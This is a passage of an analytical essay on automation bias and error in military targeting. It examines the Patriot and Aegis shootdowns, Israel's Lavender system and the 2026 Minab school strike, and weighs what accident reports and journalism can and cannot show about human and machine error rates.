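People, too, often kill because they are mistaken about a target. CNA found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. This figure is a share of the harm, not an error rate, because it leaves out the occasions on which soldiers correctly fired or held their fire. It therefore cannot be compared with a machine's error rate on a set of test images.

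Individual cases can show how several people make the same mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009 in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. After twenty hours of fighting, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

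Ramos had three seemingly separate sources that all agreed. They may not have been independent, since soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see enemies when something moves. People can therefore make correlated errors even when they don't share data with a machine. A system that tracked every friendly unit might have contradicted all three. Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting machines decide to fire in close ground combat, where he thinks they cannot judge intent and context as people can.

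Some of Project Maven's supporters make stronger claims. A member of the team who had witnessed an American friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The early detections in Somalia show that a machine can be worse. An algorithm might have held fire in the 2011 attack, but nobody tested one on what the soldiers saw that day.

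Another team member blamed delays to Maven for the deaths of ten civilians in the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which the military carried out without Maven. He argued that the ten would have lived if AI had been analysing the drone's video. This is possible but far from certain. The military's main mistake was to take an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter, and software that correctly detected a man and a car would not have corrected it. But the Air Force Inspector General's 2021 review found that the video showed a child in the strike area about two minutes before the launch. Software that flagged the child in time might have led the crew to hold fire. AI might also have helped by comparing the man's movements with those of ordinary aid workers, but that is a much harder task than the object detection Maven was then doing.

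Even strikes without AI usually involve machines. Manson recounted to Hendrix that US forces in Afghanistan in 2001 were using a device to call in a strike when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the missile struck the Americans. The operators had not misidentified the enemy, but they made a commission error by passing on coordinates that the device had changed without warning. Friendly fire records from before AI therefore don't measure how people perform alone, and better software or training on the old device could have prevented some of the errors in them.

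### Drones that steer themselves to a target

Evaluating a machine acting alone means checking whether it chose the right object, which is easy to confuse with whether it hit the object it was aiming at. For example, Ukraine has used drones with automated terminal guidance. A pilot selects a target on the video, and software keeps the drone on course during the final approach, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A higher hit rate shows that the software follows the selected object well, but not that the pilot selected the right one.

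Suppose pilots launch 100 drones, 90 at military vehicles and 10 at civilian vehicles they have mistaken for military ones. If 30 percent hit when pilots steer by hand and 80 percent hit with terminal guidance, the expected results are:

| Result | Steering by hand | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles hit | 27 | 72 |
| Civilian vehicles hit by mistake | 3 | 8 |
| Drones that hit neither | 70 | 20 |

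The guidance makes the drones much more effective, and it may save bystanders because fewer drones go astray. But more of the pilots' mistakes also end in a hit. One in ten of the vehicles hit is civilian with or without the guidance, because the software has no influence on which vehicles the pilots choose. A force that launched as many drones as it could would therefore hit more civilian vehicles than before, while one that needed a fixed number of hits could launch fewer drones and hit no more civilian vehicles than before.

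A more autonomous drone would choose its target as well. The US military tried to adapt Maven's algorithms to recognise Chinese ships, for use on cheap attack drones in a possible war over Taiwan. Manson told Hendrix that officials saw video demonstrations in which the algorithms identified Chinese destroyers. But on small drone boats, spray on the lens sometimes interrupted the tracking, and the project had trouble installing the algorithms on the manufacturers' drones. The demonstrations are also weak evidence of how often the algorithms would mistake a merchant ship for a destroyer.

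People in the military told Manson that errors matter less at sea, because a weapon that misses there hits water, while one that misses in a city hits civilians. This is true of poor aim but not of poor identification, since a drone that mistakes a ferry for a landing ship and hits it will kill the people on board.

Such errors are also difficult to measure in the field. After an accident with an air-defence system such as Patriot or Aegis, investigators can question the crew and examine recorded data, but an attack drone destroys itself. If jamming has cut its video link, which is when automation is most useful, the operators may not see what it hit. They could send another drone to look, but a burnt-out vehicle may not show who was inside. A force could therefore have an accurate count of its launches without knowing how many drones attacked the wrong object.

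## Investigations of air-defence accidents

Air-defence accidents are unusually well documented, because investigators can often question the crew and recover the system's data. Most of the cases here involve Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, or Aegis, which connects the radars, computers and missiles of US Navy warships. Both can find, track and fire at targets without human input if the crew turns on the automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of automation bias, and an Aegis cruiser's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as an example of bias against automation. The official reports partly support the first description but largely undermine the second.

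### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no orders to defend against aircraft but could protect themselves from anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the pilot began a rapid descent from 23,000 feet, believing it was safe. A battery near the border tracked the aircraft but got no reply from its IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment, which should automatically answer a coded radio query. British investigators suspected a power failure, but the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working normally (FlightGlobal, 2004).

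The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The aircraft was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. The battery's crew followed their procedure and fired, killing both airmen.

A minister told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004). Besides the IFF failure, he cited the computer's wide criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. Wide criteria match more kinds of missile but also more aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, the crew's training and the battery's "autonomous" operation. Here "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its usual links to other units, not that it fired by itself. Those units might have known that a friendly aircraft was on its way home.

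*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. This is compatible with the British findings, since a crew can correctly follow a procedure that leads to a wrong result.

In the second shootdown, a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives few other details, and its full report is classified. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

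The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms, almost a third of its total. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

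Official Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode, according to Kahn and colleagues. But they add that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required human approval, and an operator approved the engagement of a misidentified aircraft.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, similarly concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew nominally supervises it but lacks the expertise to judge when it is wrong. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his report, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

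It is less clear whether the crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias. They had a minute to decide and no IFF reply, and the published findings do not mention any evidence on their screens that contradicted the computer. Jovchevski and colleagues' definition of automation bias excludes operators who had no realistic chance to check. The term fits the Army's training and default settings better than it fits this crew, because the Army as a whole relied on the software more than its accuracy warranted in skies full of friendly aircraft.

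### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military shared with civilian airlines. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew said.

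| Time (GMT) | Data recorded by Aegis | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, sending code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | About 6,200 feet, still sending only code 6760 | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet | The ship reports an approaching F-14; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
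| 06:53 | Above 11,000 feet and climbing | An operator begins to report that it is descending |
| 06:54 | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain turns the firing key |

Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, killing everyone on board.

The first label followed standing orders for aircraft coming from Iran. The F-14 report came from a separate display on which the identification supervisor could query an aircraft's transponder. Selecting an aircraft set the distance from which the display accepted replies, but this setting did not follow the aircraft as it moved. The supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Investigators thought the display had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, and that he attributed its code to the airliner. The crew then entered "F-14" into Aegis, so the large screen in front of the captain identified the airliner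 as an F-14.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain, because the operator who made it had a console that showed the altitude rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts information to fit what they expect. The investigators also considered the simpler explanation that the operator had confused altitude with range, which was decreasing.

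The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the report on without looking at his console. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the room. He decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft, which had not answered repeated radio warnings and was still flying towards his ship.

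Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The timing partly supports Crowe's view, since the captain received correct altitudes until about 20 seconds before he turned the firing key, and by then he already had permission to fire.

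### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off. The data did show the aircraft climbing, but the investigation does not say that Aegis identified it as civilian. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Code 6760 was consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft could also send codes of that kind.

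The Department of Defense report says that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's own data. This does not show that he overruled a correct identification. The declassified text describes one rule by which Aegis could automatically label aircraft as assumed enemies that day. The rule applied only above 55,000 feet and at 1,150 knots or more, so it could not have applied to an airliner climbing through 13,000 feet at about 380 knots, or to a real F-14 on the same path. The lack of an automatic enemy label under this rule is therefore not evidence that Aegis could tell the two apart.

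The case is also not a clear reversal of automation bias. The crew neglected one correct reading, the altitude, but they also believed a misleading one, the military code. The adviser who ignored his console trusted his colleagues and never looked at it, so he never judged the machine to be wrong. His behaviour resembles weak automation bias, except that he deferred to people instead of a machine.

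The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because it was not emitting fighter radar signals and partly because of how earlier flights had behaved. Two of his crew thought it was carrying pilgrims. But the judgement was easier for him because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, based on leaks before the report came out, said that the Navy blamed the operators. The published recommendations also covered the equipment. Fogarty wanted the Navy to consider adding altitude to the large screens, which could not then display it, and to find a way to make the transponder display follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These changes would have addressed both of the crew's main mistakes, so the way Aegis presented its data was part of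 the cause, even though the data were accurate.

### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compare the two services because both use systems that can automatically identify aircraft, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire unless a person intervenes.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement by default | Several sailors identify each aircraft, even when the system is in an automatic mode |
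| Training | Routine drills and trust in the software | Personal responsibility and warnings that equipment can fail |
| Typical accident | Crew accepts a wrong classification | Crew reaches its own wrong classification |

The comparison suggests that an organisation can change which errors its crews make without buying different technology. It also suggests that telling crews to make their own decisions does not eliminate errors, because it gives them more opportunities to make mistakes of their own.

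Comparing the Patriot and Vincennes accidents does not show whether the Army or the Navy makes fewer errors. Patriot crews were defending against ballistic missiles, which leave little time for a decision, while the Vincennes faced a much slower aircraft. The accidents also happened 15 years apart. Some of the evidence for the Navy's attitude comes from a 1991 training manual, which was published after the Vincennes shootdown and so cannot establish what that crew had learned.

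Under the same manual, sailors must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get a correct IFF response. The Vincennes crew began with a similar assumption about any aircraft from Iran, and the missing IFF reply counted against the Tornado. In both cases, the lack of proof that an aircraft was harmless became a reason to treat it as hostile. This amounts to a low threshold for firing, whether a person or a computer applies it.

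### USS Gettysburg in 2024

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ship's carrier group. The cruiser fired two missiles at two returning jets within about a minute, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The first missile hit its target, but no one died. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

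The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown" and that the crew believed they were anti-ship missiles. The immediate error was therefore the crew's, as on the Vincennes. But the Navy spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis afterwards, which suggests that equipment contributed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the 152-page investigation, describes failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training.

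The Navy listed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to Janes. Forceful backup means that sailors who doubt a decision speak up and persist. An officer on the Vincennes said that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued. People in the same control room, like the soldiers in Ramos's platoon, therefore do not act as independent checks on a decision.

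### Why accident reports cannot give error rates

A detailed investigation can establish how an error happened. The Vincennes tapes, for example, show which code Aegis received, what altitude it recorded and which buttons some operators pressed. An investigation can also cover a combination of conditions that no laboratory experiment recreates, such as a jammed gun, a real threat and a crew that has trained together for months.

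Investigators study the cases that went wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of operators in air defence, includes case studies of Flight 655, the Patriot shootdowns and two other airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Such a collection can show that similar failures recur, but not how often they occur, because nobody compiles equally detailed reports on the airliners that crews correctly left alone.

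The Patriot's error rate also varies widely with the choice of denominator. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board's summary describes Patriots firing at 11 targets, of which nine were missiles and two (18 percent) were friendly aircraft. The Board also estimated that the 60 or so batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which would make the rate about one in a million or lower. None of these figures is the operators' error rate, because the summary does not report how often the software presented them with a false target.

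That missing number matters for automation bias. If only two false targets reached operators, the operators caught neither, but if 22 did and operators rejected 20, they caught 91 percent. Investigators would find the same two wrecks in either case. A force could distinguish the two cases by recording every classification that operators rejected and later establishing what the object was.

Accidents cannot show whether people, machines or teams make fewer errors. Investigators can say what might have happened if the Vincennes crew had followed the ship's data or the Patriot crew had held fire, but not how many missiles would have got through if every crew had followed the same policy. The Board thought the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, let alone to compare Patriot with an alternative system.

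### Hindsight and the evidence that survives

The rising altitude stands out to anyone reading the Vincennes timeline because they know the aircraft was an airliner, but to the crew it was one number among many during a battle. Similarly, a Patriot operator's trust in the system looks foolish in hindsight because the target was a Tornado. If the target had been a missile, the same quick approval on the same evidence would have saved the battery and would not have been called automation bias.

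The year before, the crew of USS Stark had held fire and their ship was attacked, the opposite outcome. Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on the Vincennes captain's decision. Investigators who judge each crew by its outcome could tell one to be quicker to fire and the next to be slower. As with automation bias, it is fairer to judge performance over a series of similar encounters, including those in which the threat is real.

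Investigators who know the outcome of an accident do not always condemn the crew. The Vincennes accident killed 290 people, but the inquiry found that the ship's captain had acted prudently on the information he had. The Gettysburg investigation found its captain's decision neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", although nobody died, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). However, a military that investigates itself may have other reasons to be lenient or severe, such as protecting its reputation or the rules its commanders approved.

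Witnesses' memories can also mislead investigators. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch. Investigators traced one of these memories to the wreckage, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Crowe's first public account also wrongly described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Without the tapes, the official history might have said that the crew correctly identified a threatening flight path.

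Even those tapes did not preserve what the captain and his two senior advisers did at their consoles, so investigators had to rely on testimony for the people closest to the decision. To diagnose automation bias, they would need to know what evidence each person saw and how much weight they gave it. The tapes could establish some of what each person saw, but not how they weighed it.

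## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and the Iran war

Investigators of the Patriot and Aegis accidents could question crews and recover recorded data. Public evidence on the newer software used by Israel in Gaza and by the United States against Iran comes mostly from journalists citing anonymous sources and from officials defending their own operations. The reports describe long target lists, short or missing checks and one disastrous false positive. They show how an approval process can fail but don't establish how often it does.

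### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine described a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak had marked about 37,000 of them. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts +972's finding that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

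The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software that cross-references intelligence can also produce a score, and a rule requiring an independent examination does not show how long analysts spent on it. The main dispute is about how targets were checked in practice. Six officers can establish that some units checked targets very quickly, but not how many units did. The military could answer that with records of how long reviews took and how many of Lavender's suggestions analysts rejected.

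### What the 10 percent measures

According to +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The 10 percent error rate is therefore the share of marked people whom Lavender marked wrongly. If that share held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. The figure cannot be the share of Gaza's innocent people whom Lavender marked, because Gaza had roughly half a million adult men, most of them not fighters, and a tenth of those non-fighters would have outnumbered the entire list.

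The figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. A police officer or civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government is affiliated with Hamas but is not necessarily a lawful target. +972 reported that Lavender sometimes marked such people because their communication patterns resembled those of fighters. If the staff scored them as correct, more than 10 percent of the marked people were false positives. The staff could also have missed errors in the intelligence if they used the same files as the software.

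The 10 percent error rate applied only at the threshold in use when the staff took their sample. One officer told +972 that the number of people marked changed with the threshold the army set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold to obtain more targets would normally raise the error rate.

Even a sound figure for Lavender would describe the list before anyone reviewed it, not the error rate of the human–machine team. Suppose that 100 marked people include 90 fighters, plus eight men and two women marked by mistake. An officer who checks only that each target is a man would remove the two women and approve the other 98, lowering the error rate from 10 percent to about 8 percent. An officer who examined each person's file might also remove most of the eight men, but might reject some fighters too.

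Judging whether Lavender made targeting worse also requires knowing how often analysts were wrong without it. If they misidentified 15 percent of comparable people, the software improved accuracy per target, but if they misidentified only 3 percent, it made accuracy much worse. Israel's record before the war would be a poor baseline, because analysts then mostly pursued senior figures they had a lot of intelligence on, while Lavender's list consisted largely of junior ones. Nobody has published a comparison of Lavender and unaided analysts on the same people, or an estimate of how many fighters Lavender failed to mark.

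### Deference to software or permissive rules

In December 2024, The Washington Post gave more attention to what commanders allowed. According to soldiers' testimony collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group, the military would accept about 15 civilian deaths to kill one low-ranking Hamas member. Soldiers also told the newspaper that some units required less human confirmation of Lavender's predictions than before. Some researchers read this as evidence that commanders' permissive rules explain the quick approvals and the high death toll more than operators' trust in a computer does. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly argue that such deaths come from wrongful use of the software, not from the operator's bias.

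Keating writes that Lavender's errors contributed to the high number of civilian casualties. They probably did, but permissive rules could matter more. Suppose an army strikes the homes of 100 people on a list, ten of whom are listed by mistake, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill the ten misidentified people and 500 bystanders, or 510 civilians in total. A perfect list would prevent only the ten mistaken strikes, which account for 60 of these deaths. The other 450 civilians die in strikes on correctly identified fighters. Those strikes are not targeting errors if the army expected and accepted the bystanders' deaths.

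The two explanations can both be true, because a commander who believes a list is 90 percent accurate may feel entitled to demand faster approvals. But they call for different remedies. Training operators to be more sceptical would prevent few errors in a unit whose commander gives them 20 seconds per target.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and the local prosecutor later lowered the official toll to 156. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to *Deadly Iran school strike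 casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and President Trump said in June that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the target was military.

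The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). If the mission is right, the staff chose the building but were wrong about what it was, so the strike was a false positive. That would rule out a stray missile or collateral damage from an attack on the base. The White House rejected the report. US officials had not responded to the mission's requests for information, so its finding provides little evidence about what happened inside the American targeting process.

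The Pentagon's inquiry should provide more detail, but it had not been published by late October. Investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and an official blamed the later delay on failures going back years and involving several layers of the process. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

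Bloomberg published the fullest account of the inquiry in September, citing people involved in it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists the causes as old intelligence and satellite images, and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. Jason Crow, a member of Congress, had asked for a release date by 26 October, but the Pentagon had not announced one as of 23 October.

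### Whether Maven recommended the school

Senior US officials have said that the Pentagon relied on Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Their statements don't show that Maven recommended this building. In March, Central Command declined to tell the Washington Post whether AI had played any role in the strike.

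According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. This is the best available evidence that the software was involved, but it comes from unnamed people describing an unpublished document.

An earlier account, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who blamed human error and thought AI might have caught the mistake. Despite the apparent contradiction, the two accounts are compatible if people failed to update a record and Maven then used it to recommend a target to the people making the choice.

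In Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts. These figures are of little use in explaining this strike, because nobody has reported that the software mistook the school for a barracks in an image. The reported fault was in the records. An analyst who prepared the list by hand from the same records could have chosen the same building, which is the problem of shared data that probability theory predicts.

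The software could still have made the strike more likely. Preparing a list of proposed targets took hours in earlier conflicts but minutes with Maven, according to EconoTimes. Keating reports that US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. A shorter list might have left out the building or given staff more time to check it. But even a shorter list might have included the building, because the IRGC's navy was a top target and the school was on the same block as its buildings, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

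### Whether a person approved the strike

A person very probably approved the strike at Minab. Cooper said in March that a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, said in October that he believed a person had made the decision at Minab. Neither statement is direct evidence about this strike, because Cooper was describing a general policy and Petraeus was giving his own assessment. But Bloomberg's account also describes Maven as informing a human decision, and it does not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

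It is not publicly known who that person was, how many other targets they approved at once or what they saw about this one. A commander who signs a list of several hundred sites may have looked closely at a few and assumed that staff had verified the rest. The staff may have assumed that someone had verified the building when it first entered the database. According to the Oman Observer, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the New York Times that investigators had not yet established who failed to verify the data.

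Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI informs, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Minab strike supports this warning, because the United States could have followed its policy of human approval exactly and still have struck the school.

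### Whether anyone could have caught the error

Reporters have found several signs that the building was no longer part of the base, most of them years old by the time of the strike.

| Sign that the building was no longer military | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| A wall separated it from the IRGC base | Between 2013 and 2016 |
| It had its own entrances | Between mid-2015 and early 2016 |
| Google Earth images showed an outdoor play area | As early as 2017 |
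| The school had a website and other online activity | Years before the strike |
| A note identified the site as a school | Not reported |

Livingstone cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images for the date of the wall. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the entrances and play area, and a Reuters investigation in The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, describes the online activity. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed the note and that it is unclear whether anyone carried out an optional vetting of the target.

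Time pressure alone does not explain why nobody acted on these signs. An operator may have a minute to identify an approaching aircraft, but this target was a building that had stood in the same place for years. An analyst could probably have found the error in less than half an hour by comparing recent images with old ones or searching for the school online. At half an hour per target, 50 analysts could have checked all 1,000 of the first day's targets in one ten-hour day. That is a substantial effort, but the US military could have made it before the war began.

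The error was harder to find than it looks in hindsight. Reporters knew which building to examine, while analysts would have had to check every building on the list, including many that were military. Some of the signs were also ambiguous, since a base can have internal walls and several entrances, but the play area and the website were much clearer.

The most damaging claim comes from three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that personnel ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is true, someone had the time and a reason to check the intelligence.

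It would also change what "over-reliance on AI" means in this case. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. One wrong recommendation among about 1,000 does not by itself show that their general confidence was excessive. But an alert about old intelligence marks a recommendation as less reliable than usual. Personnel who accepted such a recommendation without checking it relied too much on the software, but they also disregarded a computer's warning. Telling them simply to trust computers less could make them more likely to disregard such warnings.

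There was very little chance of catching the mistake once the missiles were in the air. Operators can redirect current versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, but only if they learn in time that the target is wrong. According to Airwars, a teacher who survived told reporters that she was in the schoolyard with preschool children when the first missile hit, and that the second hit less than a minute later. Live video might have shown the children, but it is not known whether anyone was watching the site.

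### Changes after the strike

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Keating reports that Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, upgraded the software to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target.

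Whether this helps depends on what the software checks. If it looks up the building in the same outdated database, it will confirm the mistake. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to examine. This could have caught the error at Minab, where the military's records and public sources disagreed. It would not help if a building's use had changed too recently to appear on a public map.

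More alerts will also do little good if staff ignore them. The published descriptions do not make clear whether an unresolved alert now stops a target from going forward or a hurried officer can still dismiss it. No published figures show how many wrong targets the new checks have caught or how many valid ones they have delayed.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported a case in which somebody caught a mistake. Earlier that year, US forces had prepared to intercept and board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of intelligence that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo and had misidentified it, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China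 ship* (2026) says that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, when military aircraft were already in the air. One of CNN's sources believed that the incident "almost started a war". The reports do not explain what revealed the mistake. Another analyst may have read the original documents, another agency may have objected, or new information about the cargo may have arrived by chance. Either of the first two would be evidence that the military's review process works, while the third would suggest that it failed.

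Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the available evidence does not show what the analyst asked, what the chatbot answered or whether contrary evidence was available. The analyst may have relied on wrong advice by accepting a finding the chatbot invented, or may have misread a correct but cautious answer.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident while knowing less about the data's origins. The officers who read the finished report may have been in a worse position, because if it did not mention the chatbot, they had no particular reason to ask for the original documents.

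Mistakes are also easier to correct in a boarding operation than in a missile strike. A boarding takes time to arrange, commanders can call it off late, and a crew that boards the wrong ship can look at the cargo and leave. Those features may have saved the force from this error, and they were absent at Minab.

### Claims that AI improves verification

Military officials have defended these systems mainly on grounds of speed. Cooper said that AI lets staff analyse large amounts of data, and that processes which used to take hours or days now take seconds. He argued that this helps leaders make "the right decisions faster than the enemy", but gave no evidence that more of the decisions were right.

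The Israeli military has made a stronger claim, telling the Washington Post that combining information effectively makes targeting more accurate, and that its tools had, if anything, raised accuracy and reduced collateral damage. This could be true. Software can find a contradiction between two databases that no analyst would have time to compare, and analysts can use the time saved on collecting data to check it. But the military did not publish error rates from before and after it adopted the tools.

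As Minab shows, the results of AI-assisted targeting depend heavily on how commanders use the time it saves. If staff had used the hours that Maven reportedly saved them to check old entries, the software might have helped spare the school, even though it recommended the strike. The reported alerts suggest that the platform could already help with verification, but that personnel under pressure to move quickly acted on its recommendations and not its warnings.

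### Volume and restraint

Shereshevsky sees the volume of lawful strikes as a more profound risk than deference to machines. His view draws on an article he wrote with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They argue that targeting software threatens a "principle of restraint" in the law of war, because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Software that finds targets much faster removes a practical limit on the number of attacks, and hostility between the two sides can weaken moral restraint.

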